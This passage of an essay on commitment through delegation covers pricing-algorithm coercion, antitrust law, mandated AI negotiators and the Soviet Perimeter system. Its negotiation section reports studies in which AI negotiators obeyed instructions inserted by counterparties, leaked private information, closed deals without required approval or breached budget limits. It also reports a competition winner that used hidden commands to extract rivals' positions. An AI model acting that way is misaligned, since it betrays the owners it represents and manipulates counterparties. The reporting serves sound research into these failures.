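If the other firm's price is *p* and won't change, a firm earns the most by charging (2 + *p*)/3. When both firms do this at the same time, both charge 1.00. A cartel would charge 2.00 for both products, and each firm would earn 1.

| What the algorithmic firm has | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
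|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither feature** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Commitment only** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **Speed only** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| **Both** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

With commitment only, the algorithmic firm is a Stackelberg leader. It commits to a high price, and the rival raises its own price by less and gains more than the algorithmic firm, as the second petrol station did. With speed only, the roles are reversed. The program always charges the best response to the rival's current price. The rival knows that the program will immediately answer any price cut with a cut of its own, so the rival charges more than it otherwise would.

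Either feature alone raises prices by at most 14%. Together they roughly double prices, and the algorithmic firm earns more than its share of a cartel's profits. With complete commitment, it earns more than that share even if its response is in force for only a little over half of each period.

### Why the rival goes along

Under the rule behind the last row, the program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges exactly 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the program charges (2 + the rival's price)/3.

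Brown and MacKay assume that the rival understands this rule but cares only about its profit in the current period. If the program charged 1.93 regardless of the rival's price, the rival would drop its price to 1.31 and earn about 1.29. But if the rival cuts its price from 2.15 to 2.00, the program immediately cuts its own to 1.33, and the rival earns 0.33 instead of 0.76. The rival's best alternative to 2.15 is 1.14, which also earns it 0.76, so it may as well charge 2.15.

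In the challenge game, commitment was needed to make the retaliation machine's threat credible, because retaliating meant accepting a lower payoff. Here the owner would carry out the threat even without commitment, since the punishment is the most profitable response to the rival's new price. She needs commitment to make credible her promise to stick to the rule while the rival keeps its price high. Once the rival is charging 2.15, she could earn about 1.4 by undercutting it at 1.38, more than the 1.21 she gets by sticking to the rule. If she could rewrite the program whenever she liked, the rival would expect to be undercut and would go back to 1.14.

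Brown and MacKay call this outcome coercion to distinguish it from collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) makes the same distinction: in collusion, explicit or tacit, every firm gives up profit now for profit later. A coerced rival gives up nothing, because it always charges the price that maximises its current profit. Coercion can therefore work on a rival too short-sighted to join a cartel. Customers can also be worse off than under a cartel, because the algorithmic firm pushes its rival's price above 2.00 to drive customers to its own product.

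The outcome depends heavily on the rival not caring how the profits are split. In the Berlin experiment on sales bonuses, managers gave up money to avoid falling behind a rival. Here the rival could hold the algorithmic firm's profit down to 0.82 by charging 1.14, without losing anything itself. An owner who feared this would have to leave the rival a larger share, for example by having the program match the rival's price instead of undercutting it. If the program matches immediately, the rival does best by charging 2.00, and both firms earn 1.

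Brown and MacKay find that coercion is still an equilibrium when the rival plans ahead, but no longer the only one. The rival might also buy a fast program of its own, and they suggest that firms could then end up in an arms race for speed. Adding competitors weakens coercion only slowly. In their example, a single algorithmic firm facing ten slower rivals still raises prices to 18% above the competitive level.

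### Rivals that learn by trial and error

A rival that doesn't know the rule would never find the price of 2.15. If it started at 1.00 and raised its price in small steps, its profit would rise until the price reached 1.14 and then fall, so the rival would stop there. To coerce such a rival, the owner needs a rule that rewards every small increase.

In Brown and MacKay's solution, the program charges a fixed percentage of the rival's price. If it responds immediately, the best percentage in the example is about 92%. The table compares the two rules.

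| Rival's price | Rival's profit under the all-or-nothing rule | Rival's profit under the 92% rule |
|---|---|---|
| **1.00** | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| **1.14** | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| **1.50** | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| **1.73** | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| **2.00** | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| **2.15** | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Under the 92% rule, the rival raises its price to 1.73 and keeps it there. The program charges 1.60, its owner earns about 1.07, and the rival earns 0.87. To reach this price, the rival needs to know only its own prices and profits. It may not realise that it faces a program, and will conclude that its customers don't mind paying more.

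In one of Brown and MacKay's simulations, where the program's response was in force for 70% of each period, a rival that started below the competitive price took about 20 periods to reach the owner's target. Random swings in demand made prices more erratic but didn't change where they ended up on average. If both firms instead learn in this way and set prices at the same time, prices settle at 1.00.

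A pricing program can partly avoid the requirement that the other side know the delegate's instructions, because a rival encounters the program every day and can learn what it does from the results. A hidden retaliation machine is useless because the rival learns what it does only by triggering it. The owner of a pricing program still has to leave the rule unchanged for longer than the rival takes to learn it. The rival also can't be running a percentage rule of its own, since two such rules once drove the price of a book on Amazon to nearly $24 million.

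Learning also changes what an owner should tell her own software. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who enter their goals into agents that then play a game repeatedly. The agents minimise regret, meaning that each adjusts its behaviour until it does about as well as the best single fixed choice would have done. Kolumbus and Nisan find that users generally gain by giving their own agents false information, including in markets where firms compete on quantity.

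In the copper market, an owner who tells her agent that copper costs 15 less per unit than it really does gets the same result as one who pays her manager a bonus of 15. The other company's agent doesn't need to see the false figure, because it reacts to the copper that reaches the market. The owner could still gain by correcting the figure later, but only until the other agent adjusted. If both owners lie to their agents, both end up worse off, as with the bonuses.

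### When both firms choose programs

Brown and MacKay give only one firm an algorithm. In *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022), both sellers in a two-seller market use programs that set a price based on the competitor's current price. The programs respond quickly, but each seller can replace its own only occasionally. Before replacing it, the seller can try a few prices to find out how the other program behaves.

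With only two possible prices, a program can do one of four things: always charge the low price, always charge the high one, copy the competitor or do the opposite. In one of Lamba and Zhuk's examples, each seller earns 1 per customer if both prices are low and 2 if both are high. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

Suppose seller A's program always charges the low price. Seller B loses nothing by using a program that copies A's price, because both prices are low either way. When A can next replace its program, it sees that B will follow it up to the high price, so A does best by switching to a copying program that starts with the high price. Both then earn 2. B's program commits B to matching a price increase rather than undercutting it, which a human manager would find hard to promise.

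Lamba and Zhuk conclude that some collusion is inevitable. They find that the high price is the only outcome that lasts for two standard kinds of demand. With more possible prices, both sellers always earn more than under ordinary competition, and at least one eventually earns close to a monopolist's share or more.

The conclusion that high prices are inevitable is too strong, because it depends on each seller responding only to the other's current program and ignoring the other's past behavior. When Lamba and Zhuk drop this restriction and let sellers care a lot about what happens after the next change of program, low prices can last as well. They reasonably consider the strategies needed for this unrealistically complicated, but that only makes high prices likely.

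*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) argues that algorithms inevitably lead to collusion if firms are committed to them in the short run and competitors can learn what they are. According to Lamba and Zhuk, Salcedo proved this only for sellers who almost never get to change their programs. A seller that discounts the future at 5% a year and changes its program about once in 180 years would still give later programs a tenth of the weight in its decisions. If it changed its program five times a year, it would give them 99% of the weight.

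Prices can be high without a program that punishes anyone. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one firm commits to a regret-minimising algorithm and a second firm then chooses roughly the best response to it. Prices rise above the competitive level, even though the first firm's algorithm could be one that any seller might use to find a good price.

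### Evidence from shops and petrol stations

Firms differ in how quickly they change prices. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers that sell them. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. The fast retailers reacted quickly to the slow ones. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

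The speed-only case predicts this order, though slow retailers might charge more for other reasons, such as having customers who don't compare prices. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the data and estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and the retailers' profits by 10%. These effects are simulated, so they depend on the model being right.

Australia provides something closer to an experiment. Its five major petrol retailers used to share their stations' prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a platform called Informed Sources, which the public couldn't see. The competition authority took them to court in 2014, and one retailer left the platform as part of the settlement. That retailer had never been faster than the other four, and leaving made it slower. The other four could still follow its prices because Informed Sources began collecting them by hand.

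The authority expected more competition, but prices rose. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, estimate that margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at the retailer that left and by 3.4 cents at the others, or by roughly half. The retailer that left lost a third of its market share and its profits rose by only 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38% to 77%. Again the slower firm charges more and its faster rivals gain more. The paper argues that a retailer that can't see its rivals' prices has in effect committed to its own prices, and it credits Schelling with the idea that ignorance can be an advantage.

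The result is good evidence that slowness can work as a commitment, because the change came from a court case rather than from the retailers' own plans. But commitment may not be the whole explanation. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), by the same economists, models the platform as a tool for coordination and points out that removing one participant may do little to stop it. The four retailers that stayed could still watch one another as closely as before.

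The German evidence fits coercion less well. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise their study with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu of petrol stations in Germany. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that bought it. The researchers therefore looked for stations where at least two of four measures of pricing behaviour changed abruptly within four weeks. These measures included how often prices changed and how fast they responded to competitors. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

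Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the study used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. It found that adoption raised margins by about 15%, with a much stronger effect where a station had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted. An earlier version, by Assad, gave lower figures of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

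Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that in markets with two stations, margins rose only where both adopted the software. If one fast station could coerce a slow one, margins should also have risen where only one adopted. The result looks more like Lamba and Zhuk's market than the one in Brown and MacKay's 2025 model. After all the stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow an increase. A shared supplier may also have linked the stations. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, but Assad, Clark and colleagues couldn't observe whether competing stations were using the same program.

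On Amazon, pricing programs at first lowered prices. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using one cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by almost 10%. Many of these programs undercut the cheapest competitor, so they also raise their price when that competitor does. Other sellers learned to exploit this with "resetting" programs, which they use to raise their own price regularly to try to get competitors to follow. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

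Based on his model, Musolff suggests that average prices could reach the monopoly level if this continues. This is a forecast, since resetting was still relatively rare in his data. Fisher (2025) goes further and argues that the lower prices from pricing algorithms are short-lived, partly because no tool could be profitable if it always reduced prices. But a seller can profit from a tool that only ever undercuts, by taking customers from competitors, just as the copper company's owner gained from a bonus that lowered the market price.

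None of these studies documents an owner who wanted to change a price but couldn't. Suppliers of German petrol-pricing software say most users let it run without human intervention, and suppliers elsewhere advertise that sellers can "set it and forget it". Owners who forget their pricing rules are committed to them in practice, though only through inattention. A manager who watches the program and can step in, as in Matthew Leisten's model, is less firmly committed.

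### What competition law forbids

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A firm that writes a rule to charge 92% of its rival's price hasn't agreed with anyone. Clark and Ershov said in 2023 that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions. Section 1 is even harder to apply to coercion than to tacit collusion, because a rival that doesn't know about the program can't have reached an understanding with its owner. American law also forbids a single firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but it doesn't forbid a high price in itself.

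Pricing software draws more legal scrutiny when competitors use the same product. The supplier can then coordinate them, especially if it collects private information from each. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, of helping landlords coordinate in this way. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents.

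Using the same pricing software as competitors doesn't by itself commit a firm to the software's prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. A federal appeals court ruled for the hotels in August 2025. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court found that the separate licences didn't restrain competition, because no hotel had to accept the software's recommended prices.

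Two states have since passed laws about shared software. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords and recommends what to charge. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. The law doesn't seem to cover coercion in Brown and MacKay's sense, because the algorithmic firm in their model uses its own program and doesn't recommend prices to its rival.

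The same gap exists for Amazon's sellers. The competition-policy site The Sling points out that their pricing programs, unlike the software in the RealPage litigation, involve no obvious sharing of sensitive information, yet the programs' suppliers advertise that they "avoid price wars".

The American case that comes closest to testing a unilateral rule is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 suit against Amazon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the commission alleged that a secret algorithm identified products whose prices rivals tended to match. The commission alleges in its complaint that Amazon then raised those prices and kept them high once the rivals had followed. It calls this an unfair method of competition, which it can challenge without proving an agreement. The court set the trial for February 2027.

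Some lawyers and economists want courts and regulators to examine the pricing rules themselves. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that tacit collusion between algorithms already counts as a kind of agreement, and that courts could order firms to avoid particular algorithms without controlling prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish a price cut. This test would catch the all-or-nothing rule, but it might well miss the 92% rule, which looks like an ordinary discount.

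In the first version of their earlier paper, from 2019, Brown and MacKay proposed a simpler rule that would forbid pricing programs to take rivals' prices into account but still let them respond to changes in demand. This would remove both the threat and the promise, but it would also stop firms from automatically undercutting a competitor's low price. The Australian case suggests that any such rule should apply to every firm in the market, because preventing only one firm from seeing its rivals' prices raised prices.

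A platform such as Amazon could limit pricing speed without any new law, since it decides how often sellers may change their prices. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, a platform that cares at least as much about customers as about sellers' profits gives no seller an advantage in speed or commitment. A platform that cares only about sellers' profits gives some sellers both advantages. A platform that sells its own products and cares only about the profit on those keeps the fastest pricing program and the firmest commitment for itself.

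## Does an AI negotiator told not to concede get a better deal?

A shop can keep selling even if its rival ignores its pricing program, but a negotiation ends without a deal if one side sets a limit that the other won't meet. Schelling's house buyer, whose board had capped his offers at $16,000, was counting on the seller to come down to that price rather than lose the sale. A company can limit an AI negotiator in the same way by forbidding it to accept less than a set share. According to the business school MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers.

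### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two sides have to divide 100 units, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Each sends a negotiator who is either flexible or firm, and a firm one can't accept less than 70.

| Shares of Side A and Side B | Side B is flexible | Side B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A is flexible** | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| **Side A is firm** | 70 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

Each side wants to be firm if the other is flexible, but flexible if the other is firm. The first side to visibly commit to being firm therefore gets 70.

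If neither side can go first, each may end up choosing at random whether to be firm or flexible. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is firm. A firm negotiator then expects 70(1 − *p*) units, and a flexible one expects 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, or 50 − 20*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. Each side is then firm 40% of the time, and talks fail 16% of the time. Each side expects 42 units, less than the 50 it would get if neither could commit.

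Higher demands make this worse. If a firm negotiator demands *d* units, each side is firm with probability (*d* − 50)/50 and expects *d*(100 − *d*)/50 units. With a demand of 60, talks fail 4% of the time and each side expects 48. With a demand of 90, they fail 64% of the time and each side expects 18. A flexible negotiator who faces a demand for 90 gets only 10, so she loses little by being firm instead.

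An owner who could get 50 by being flexible does better on average by telling the AI to insist on 70 only if the other side concedes more than five times in seven.

### Mandates that may not hold

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford studied bargainers who try to commit themselves before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Each later learns this about himself but not about the other. Both may have good reason to try to commit, but talks break down if both then find they would lose too much by backing down.

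The 100-unit example shows why both sides would try to be firm. Suppose a firm mandate holds with probability *q*, and otherwise the negotiator turns out to be flexible. If both sides try to be firm, each expects 50(1 − *q*²) units. If only one side tries, the other expects 50 − 20*q*. As long as *q* is below 0.4, trying is better whatever the other side does. If *q* is 0.3, for example, the two sides face the same dilemma as the copper owners: both try, talks fail 9% of the time, and each side expects 45.5 units instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried.

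If *q* is above 0.4, deadlock is too likely when both sides use firm mandates, so each side goes back to choosing at random whether to use one. The more reliable the mandates are, the less often each side uses them. These effects cancel out exactly, so talks fail 16% of the time at any *q* above 0.4. An owner gains from a more reliable mandate only if the other side can't get one too, or can't get one in time.

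A prompt that tells an AI negotiator not to concede is an uncertain commitment. The owner might edit it, the model might ignore it, and the other side can't tell how likely either is.

### Why suspicion of stubbornness causes delay

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul show that talks can stall even if nobody has committed to anything. In their model, each bargainer has a small chance of being obstinate, which means demanding a fixed share and never taking less. Everyone else is flexible but can pretend to be obstinate.

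Suppose both sides demand 70, and a day's delay makes any deal worth 1% less to them. A flexible bargainer who concedes gets 30, so waiting one more day costs her 0.3 units. If the other side concedes first, she gets 70, which is 40 more. She is therefore willing to wait only if the other side has a 0.3/40 chance of conceding that day, or 0.75%. In equilibrium, each side concedes at exactly this rate, because otherwise the other would either give in immediately or never give in. If Side A demands a share *a* and Side B demands a share *b*, the general formula is

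A's concession rate = B's discount rate × (1 − *a*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The talks continue because each side suspects the other may be obstinate. If both were known to be flexible, holding out wouldn't be evidence of obstinacy. If each starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate, that chance rises with every day a side doesn't concede. After about 307 days, nine bargainers in ten would have conceded, so one who hasn't has a 10% chance of being obstinate. By day 614, only obstinate bargainers would be left.

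A flexible bargainer can't end the standoff by proposing a compromise. The offer would reveal that she is flexible, and the other side, who might still be obstinate, would have reason to wait for her to give in. So she either keeps pretending or gives in completely. Each flexible side expects 30 units, the same as if it had conceded on the first day, and delay wastes almost all of the other 40. Abreu and Gul find that when bargainers can choose among many possible demands, they choose more modest ones, and the delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very unlikely.

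A side gains a lot if it is more likely than the other to be obstinate. If Side A has a 10% chance of being obstinate and Side B has a 1% chance, B concedes at the start 90% of the time, and a flexible A expects 66 units. A company might therefore gain by replacing a human negotiator with software that suppliers think is ten times as likely to be obstinate, even if they think it probably isn't.

Patience has a similar effect. If both sides have a 1% chance of being obstinate but a day's delay reduces the deal's value to A by only 0.5%, B again concedes at the start 90% of the time. An AI negotiator may make its owner more patient if she dislikes haggling, because software can keep negotiating for almost nothing, but it doesn't help if she needs the goods by Friday.

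### Setting a minimum price

A mandate can cost its owner some deals even if the other side has none, because she rarely knows how much the other side could pay. Take a seller whose good costs her nothing and a buyer who values it at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The seller's agent finds out the buyer's value and normally settles on half of it, so the average price is 25. If the agent can't accept less than *m*, the price is halfway between *m* and the buyer's value, and there is no sale if the buyer's value is below *m*. The seller's average revenue is then

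(100 − *m*)(100 + 3*m*) / 400

which is highest when *m* is a third of 100. The seller loses one buyer in three, but her average revenue rises from 25 to 33.3.

Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, analyse a fuller version in which the seller also has to motivate her agent to work. In one of their numerical examples, the agent fails to make a deal 39% of the time, which wastes 16% of the total gains from trade. But the seller's expected payoff is over 65% higher than if she did not use the contract strategically. Judging the mandate by how many deals it produced would therefore lead her to abandon it even though it benefits her.

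Cai and Cont suggest that American car dealers do something similar. Salesmen usually earn 25–30% of the gross profit on a car, measured from the invoice price. But the manufacturer later refunds the dealer part of that price, usually 2–3%, and often adds other rebates. A salesman therefore has no reason to sell below the invoice price, even when the dealer would still profit.

This assumes that the buyer knows about the minimum price and that nobody can renegotiate it. If a buyer can't pay the minimum, the seller and her agent would both gain by lowering it. But like Dewatripont's workers, a seller who can't tell whether the buyer is poor or the agent is lazy has a reason to refuse every request for an exception. Cai and Cont add that a seller with many customers or many agents may also refuse to protect her reputation.

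The dealer loses some of this protection if she uses an AI negotiator. She can read every message it has exchanged, so she has all the information it has about the customer and will find it harder to refuse a profitable exception. But a company that runs the same software in thousands of negotiations has more reason to protect its reputation, because all its suppliers could start asking for exceptions after it makes one.

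### Do tougher AI negotiators win more?

The largest test is a competition run by researchers at MIT and described in the first version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, all of which ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. Each negotiator bargained with every other one over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Another model scored the instructions from 0 to 100 for dominance and for warmth. One set, based on Donald Trump's book *The Art of the Deal*, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth.

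In the chair negotiations, dominance had no statistically significant effect on the negotiator's share or on how often it made a deal. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides had several issues to trade off, dominant negotiators got more from the deals they made. But negotiators with the most dominant instructions scored only about 41 points more per deal than those with the least dominant, on a base of about 1,800, and the two sides' combined score fell slightly.

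Warmth mattered more. By these estimates, the coldest negotiators made a deal over the chair about 55% of the time and the warmest about 73%. In the lease and job negotiations, the warmest earned about 61 points less per deal than the coldest, but made enough extra deals to finish about 259 points ahead.

MIT Sloan's article on the competition is less favourable to toughness, reporting that aggressive negotiators were more likely to end up without a deal. This may be compatible with the early estimates, which compare instructions that differ in dominance but are equally warm. Aggressive instructions are often cold as well, and cold negotiators lost deals. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in the article that warmth may matter less if the other side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating anyway.

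In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested AI negotiators with real goods. Sixty-nine employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how it should bargain. Their AI agents then traded with one another without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison.

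Some employees asked for aggressive bargaining, including one who wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Across the four markets, these instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and could easily have been due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Using a better model made a clearer difference. Anthropic's strongest model at the time sold the same item for $2.68 more than its smallest model did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

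The employees chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, and a trial this small could miss a modest effect. They were also trading with colleagues for small sums. Still, an aggressive tone seems to have brought little benefit in both tests. This is consistent with the theory, because a negotiator who sounds aggressive can still concede, so the other side has no reason to treat the tone as a commitment.

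A negotiator's opening demands may matter more than its tone. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bargain over several issues at once and found that opening offers largely determined the final terms.

In another test, tougher sellers made more profit per sale but closed fewer sales. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over cars, electronics and property. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 fell between these extremes and earned the most in total, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. Because the models differ in skill as well as toughness, the comparison can't show what would happen if an owner told one of them to stand firm.

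Zhu and colleagues varied the buyer's budget, which comes closer to varying a mandate. Buyers with tight budgets got larger discounts, by up to nearly 9 percentage points. This is partly because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can't buy without a discount. But buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford instead of pushing for a better one. The sellers normally didn't know the budget, so a tight one seems to have worked mainly by making the buyer's own agent bargain harder, which may help the buyer but isn't commitment.

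The worst result for toughness comes from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026). Liu wrote a simple program that never conceded and tested it in negotiations over such things as refunds, medical bills and used goods. The other side walked away in 97% of cases, but Liu had scripted it to leave if, from the fifth turn on, it received two proposals in a row that were far beyond anything it could accept. The result applies to a negotiator who demands the impossible, and would probably be different for one who insisted on 70 of the 100 units being divided.

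### Do models keep to a limit?

A mandate works as a commitment only if the negotiator follows it. Zhu and colleagues told AI buyers never to exceed their budget and AI sellers never to accept less than the wholesale cost. Depending on the model, buyers went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases and sellers sold at a loss in 0.31% to 7.91%.

These averages include easy cases, and the models were least reliable when the other side was pressing against their mandate, which is the only time a mandate is tested. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the list price. When the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost, so that no acceptable deal existed, the weakest seller sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of cases. Even o4-mini, which never sold at a loss otherwise, sometimes did so in these cases.

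Liu put more kinds of pressure on 17 newer models whose weights are public. The other side might invent a deadline, cite a nonexistent policy or insert an instruction to accept into its message. The models followed such inserted instructions, including instructions to reveal personal details, in 5% to 57% of the relevant cases. In 48% of their agreements, the models broke at least one duty to the owner. These breaches include leaking private information and making deals without a required approval, so the share of agreements below the owner's limit may be far lower than 48%.

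Liu turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, and Zhu and colleagues used models that are now old, so current models may do better. An owner can also add a separate program that blocks any acceptance below the limit. This would protect the price, but the model could still give away other things. When Liu tried a guard written in code on one model, the share of negotiations with no breach and the right outcome didn't rise much.

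Models also differ in how readily they concede without instructions to be tough. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and models bargaining over a price between $225,000 and $235,000, using an index in which higher numbers mean slower concessions. When the negotiators could exchange only offers, people scored about 0.60 to 0.65. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller. The same written mandate could therefore lead to very different bargaining depending on which model the owner uses.

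### Does the other side know about the limit?

These tests generally treat a negotiator's limit as secret. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instructs the buyer never to reveal the highest price it can accept, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also gives each side private limits.

| | The negotiator's limit | What the other side knew | Could the owner change the limit? |
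|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhu and colleagues** | A budget or a wholesale cost | Nothing, unless the negotiator revealed it | No |
| **Anthropic** | A minimum price from the interview | The asking price, but not the minimum | Not once trading began |
| **Liu** | A value below which it must never accept | Nothing, unless the negotiator revealed it | Yes, and owners tightened it in 30% of situations |

AI negotiators can leak secrets like these. The negotiator that won the largest share in the MIT competition used commands hidden in its messages to get other negotiators to reveal their positions, then pressed them to agree to the worst terms they would accept. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers disclosed a generous budget when asked, and that sellers then raised their price towards it, sometimes above the list price.

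Liu found that a careful program that did not reveal its limit got 70% of the largest possible gain above that limit. When Liu added one sentence in which the program stated its limit, its gain fell to zero because the other side offered exactly that amount and refused to go higher.

This is compatible with Schelling's wish for the house seller to know about the $16,000 limit, because the limit in Liu's test is the worst deal the owner would really accept, while Schelling's buyer would have paid up to $20,000. Suppose a negotiator dividing the 100 units would really settle for 20. If she admits this, she gets 20. If her owner has forbidden her to take less than 70, and she can prove it, the other side has to choose between 30 and nothing.

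An owner would probably do well against Liu's scripted opponent by setting the negotiator's limit well above her real minimum, because the opponent offers whatever limit the negotiator states. She would get that higher amount whenever the other side could afford it. But Liu counts only gains above the stated limit, so the deal would score zero even if it was very good for the owner.

Opponents that run on language models may not respond to a mandate as the theory predicts, even if they know about it. When Cosentino and colleagues told some agents what the other side wanted, the agents understood this early on but didn't reliably use it to get better terms. An opponent that can't turn such knowledge into a strategy might also fail to see that it should accept 30 units. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until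 the talks reached the 30-round limit. Those sellers could still have gone lower, though, so the buyers weren't necessarily wrong to keep asking.

None of these studies tests a mandate that the other side knows about and the owner can't change, so they can't show whether an AI negotiator gets a better deal when it is committed in Schelling's sense. A direct test would randomly give some negotiators a firm limit, tell only some of their opponents about it, and let only some owners change it during the talks. If commitment works, the limit should help most when the opponent knows about it and the owner can't change it. If a secret limit helps just as much, the benefit comes from making the negotiator more persistent.

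The test would have to count failed talks as zero, since a negotiator who wins 70 units per deal but reaches a deal in only two of every three talks averages less than 47 units per talk. It would also need human opponents as well as programs. The managers in the Berlin market gave up profit rather than yield to a tougher rival, and a person offered 30 units by a machine that can't offer more might likewise reject the offer.

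## Do automated threats of retaliation deter more than human ones?

A leader who carries out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power risks the destruction of his own country, while a negotiator who turns down a bad offer loses only one deal. The leader's opponents therefore have good reason to doubt that he would carry out the threat. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a Soviet general recalls a 1972 command exercise in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was supposed to push a button. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

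Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that a leader can make a nuclear threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer. The consequences of carrying out the threat won't affect the computer's decision unless someone has programmed it to take them into account. A state can also raise the risk of war by putting its missiles on high alert, making threats in public or letting junior officers launch, but a person still has to decide to fire. Automation removes more of that choice, though not all of it, because people design the system, switch it on and may be able to stop it.

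The argument that automated threats deter more than human ones goes back to Schelling, who compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken in which one driver throws his steering wheel out of the car. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, applies his idea of a "little black box" that responds automatically to an attack. An enemy gains less by testing the other side's resolve when the response is more automatic.

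Automation can also solve a different problem. An enemy may believe that a leader would retaliate but hope to kill him before he can give the order. A state that fears this wants to be sure that it can retaliate, whereas the principal in the challenge game could retaliate but would rather not.

### What the Soviet Union built

The best-known automated nuclear system, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, mainly addressed the danger that an attack would kill the leadership. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an early public account of the system, the American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (1993) explains that the military's general staff would first switch it on by sending a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station's equipment would then monitor for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff. If it detected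 both, it would send a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, transmitting orders that could fire the missiles without their crews.

The Soviet Union tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A communications rocket took off from one test site and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

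People remained part of the system, which went on combat duty in 1985. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out some mechanical steps and that everything else was automatic. Later accounts describe a larger human role. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, if the link to the leadership failed, the system would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers who would have decided whether to launch the rockets. He says the Soviets also considered a system that needed no human action, but thought it crazy. Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about how much the state built, but a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, also calls it "partially automatic."

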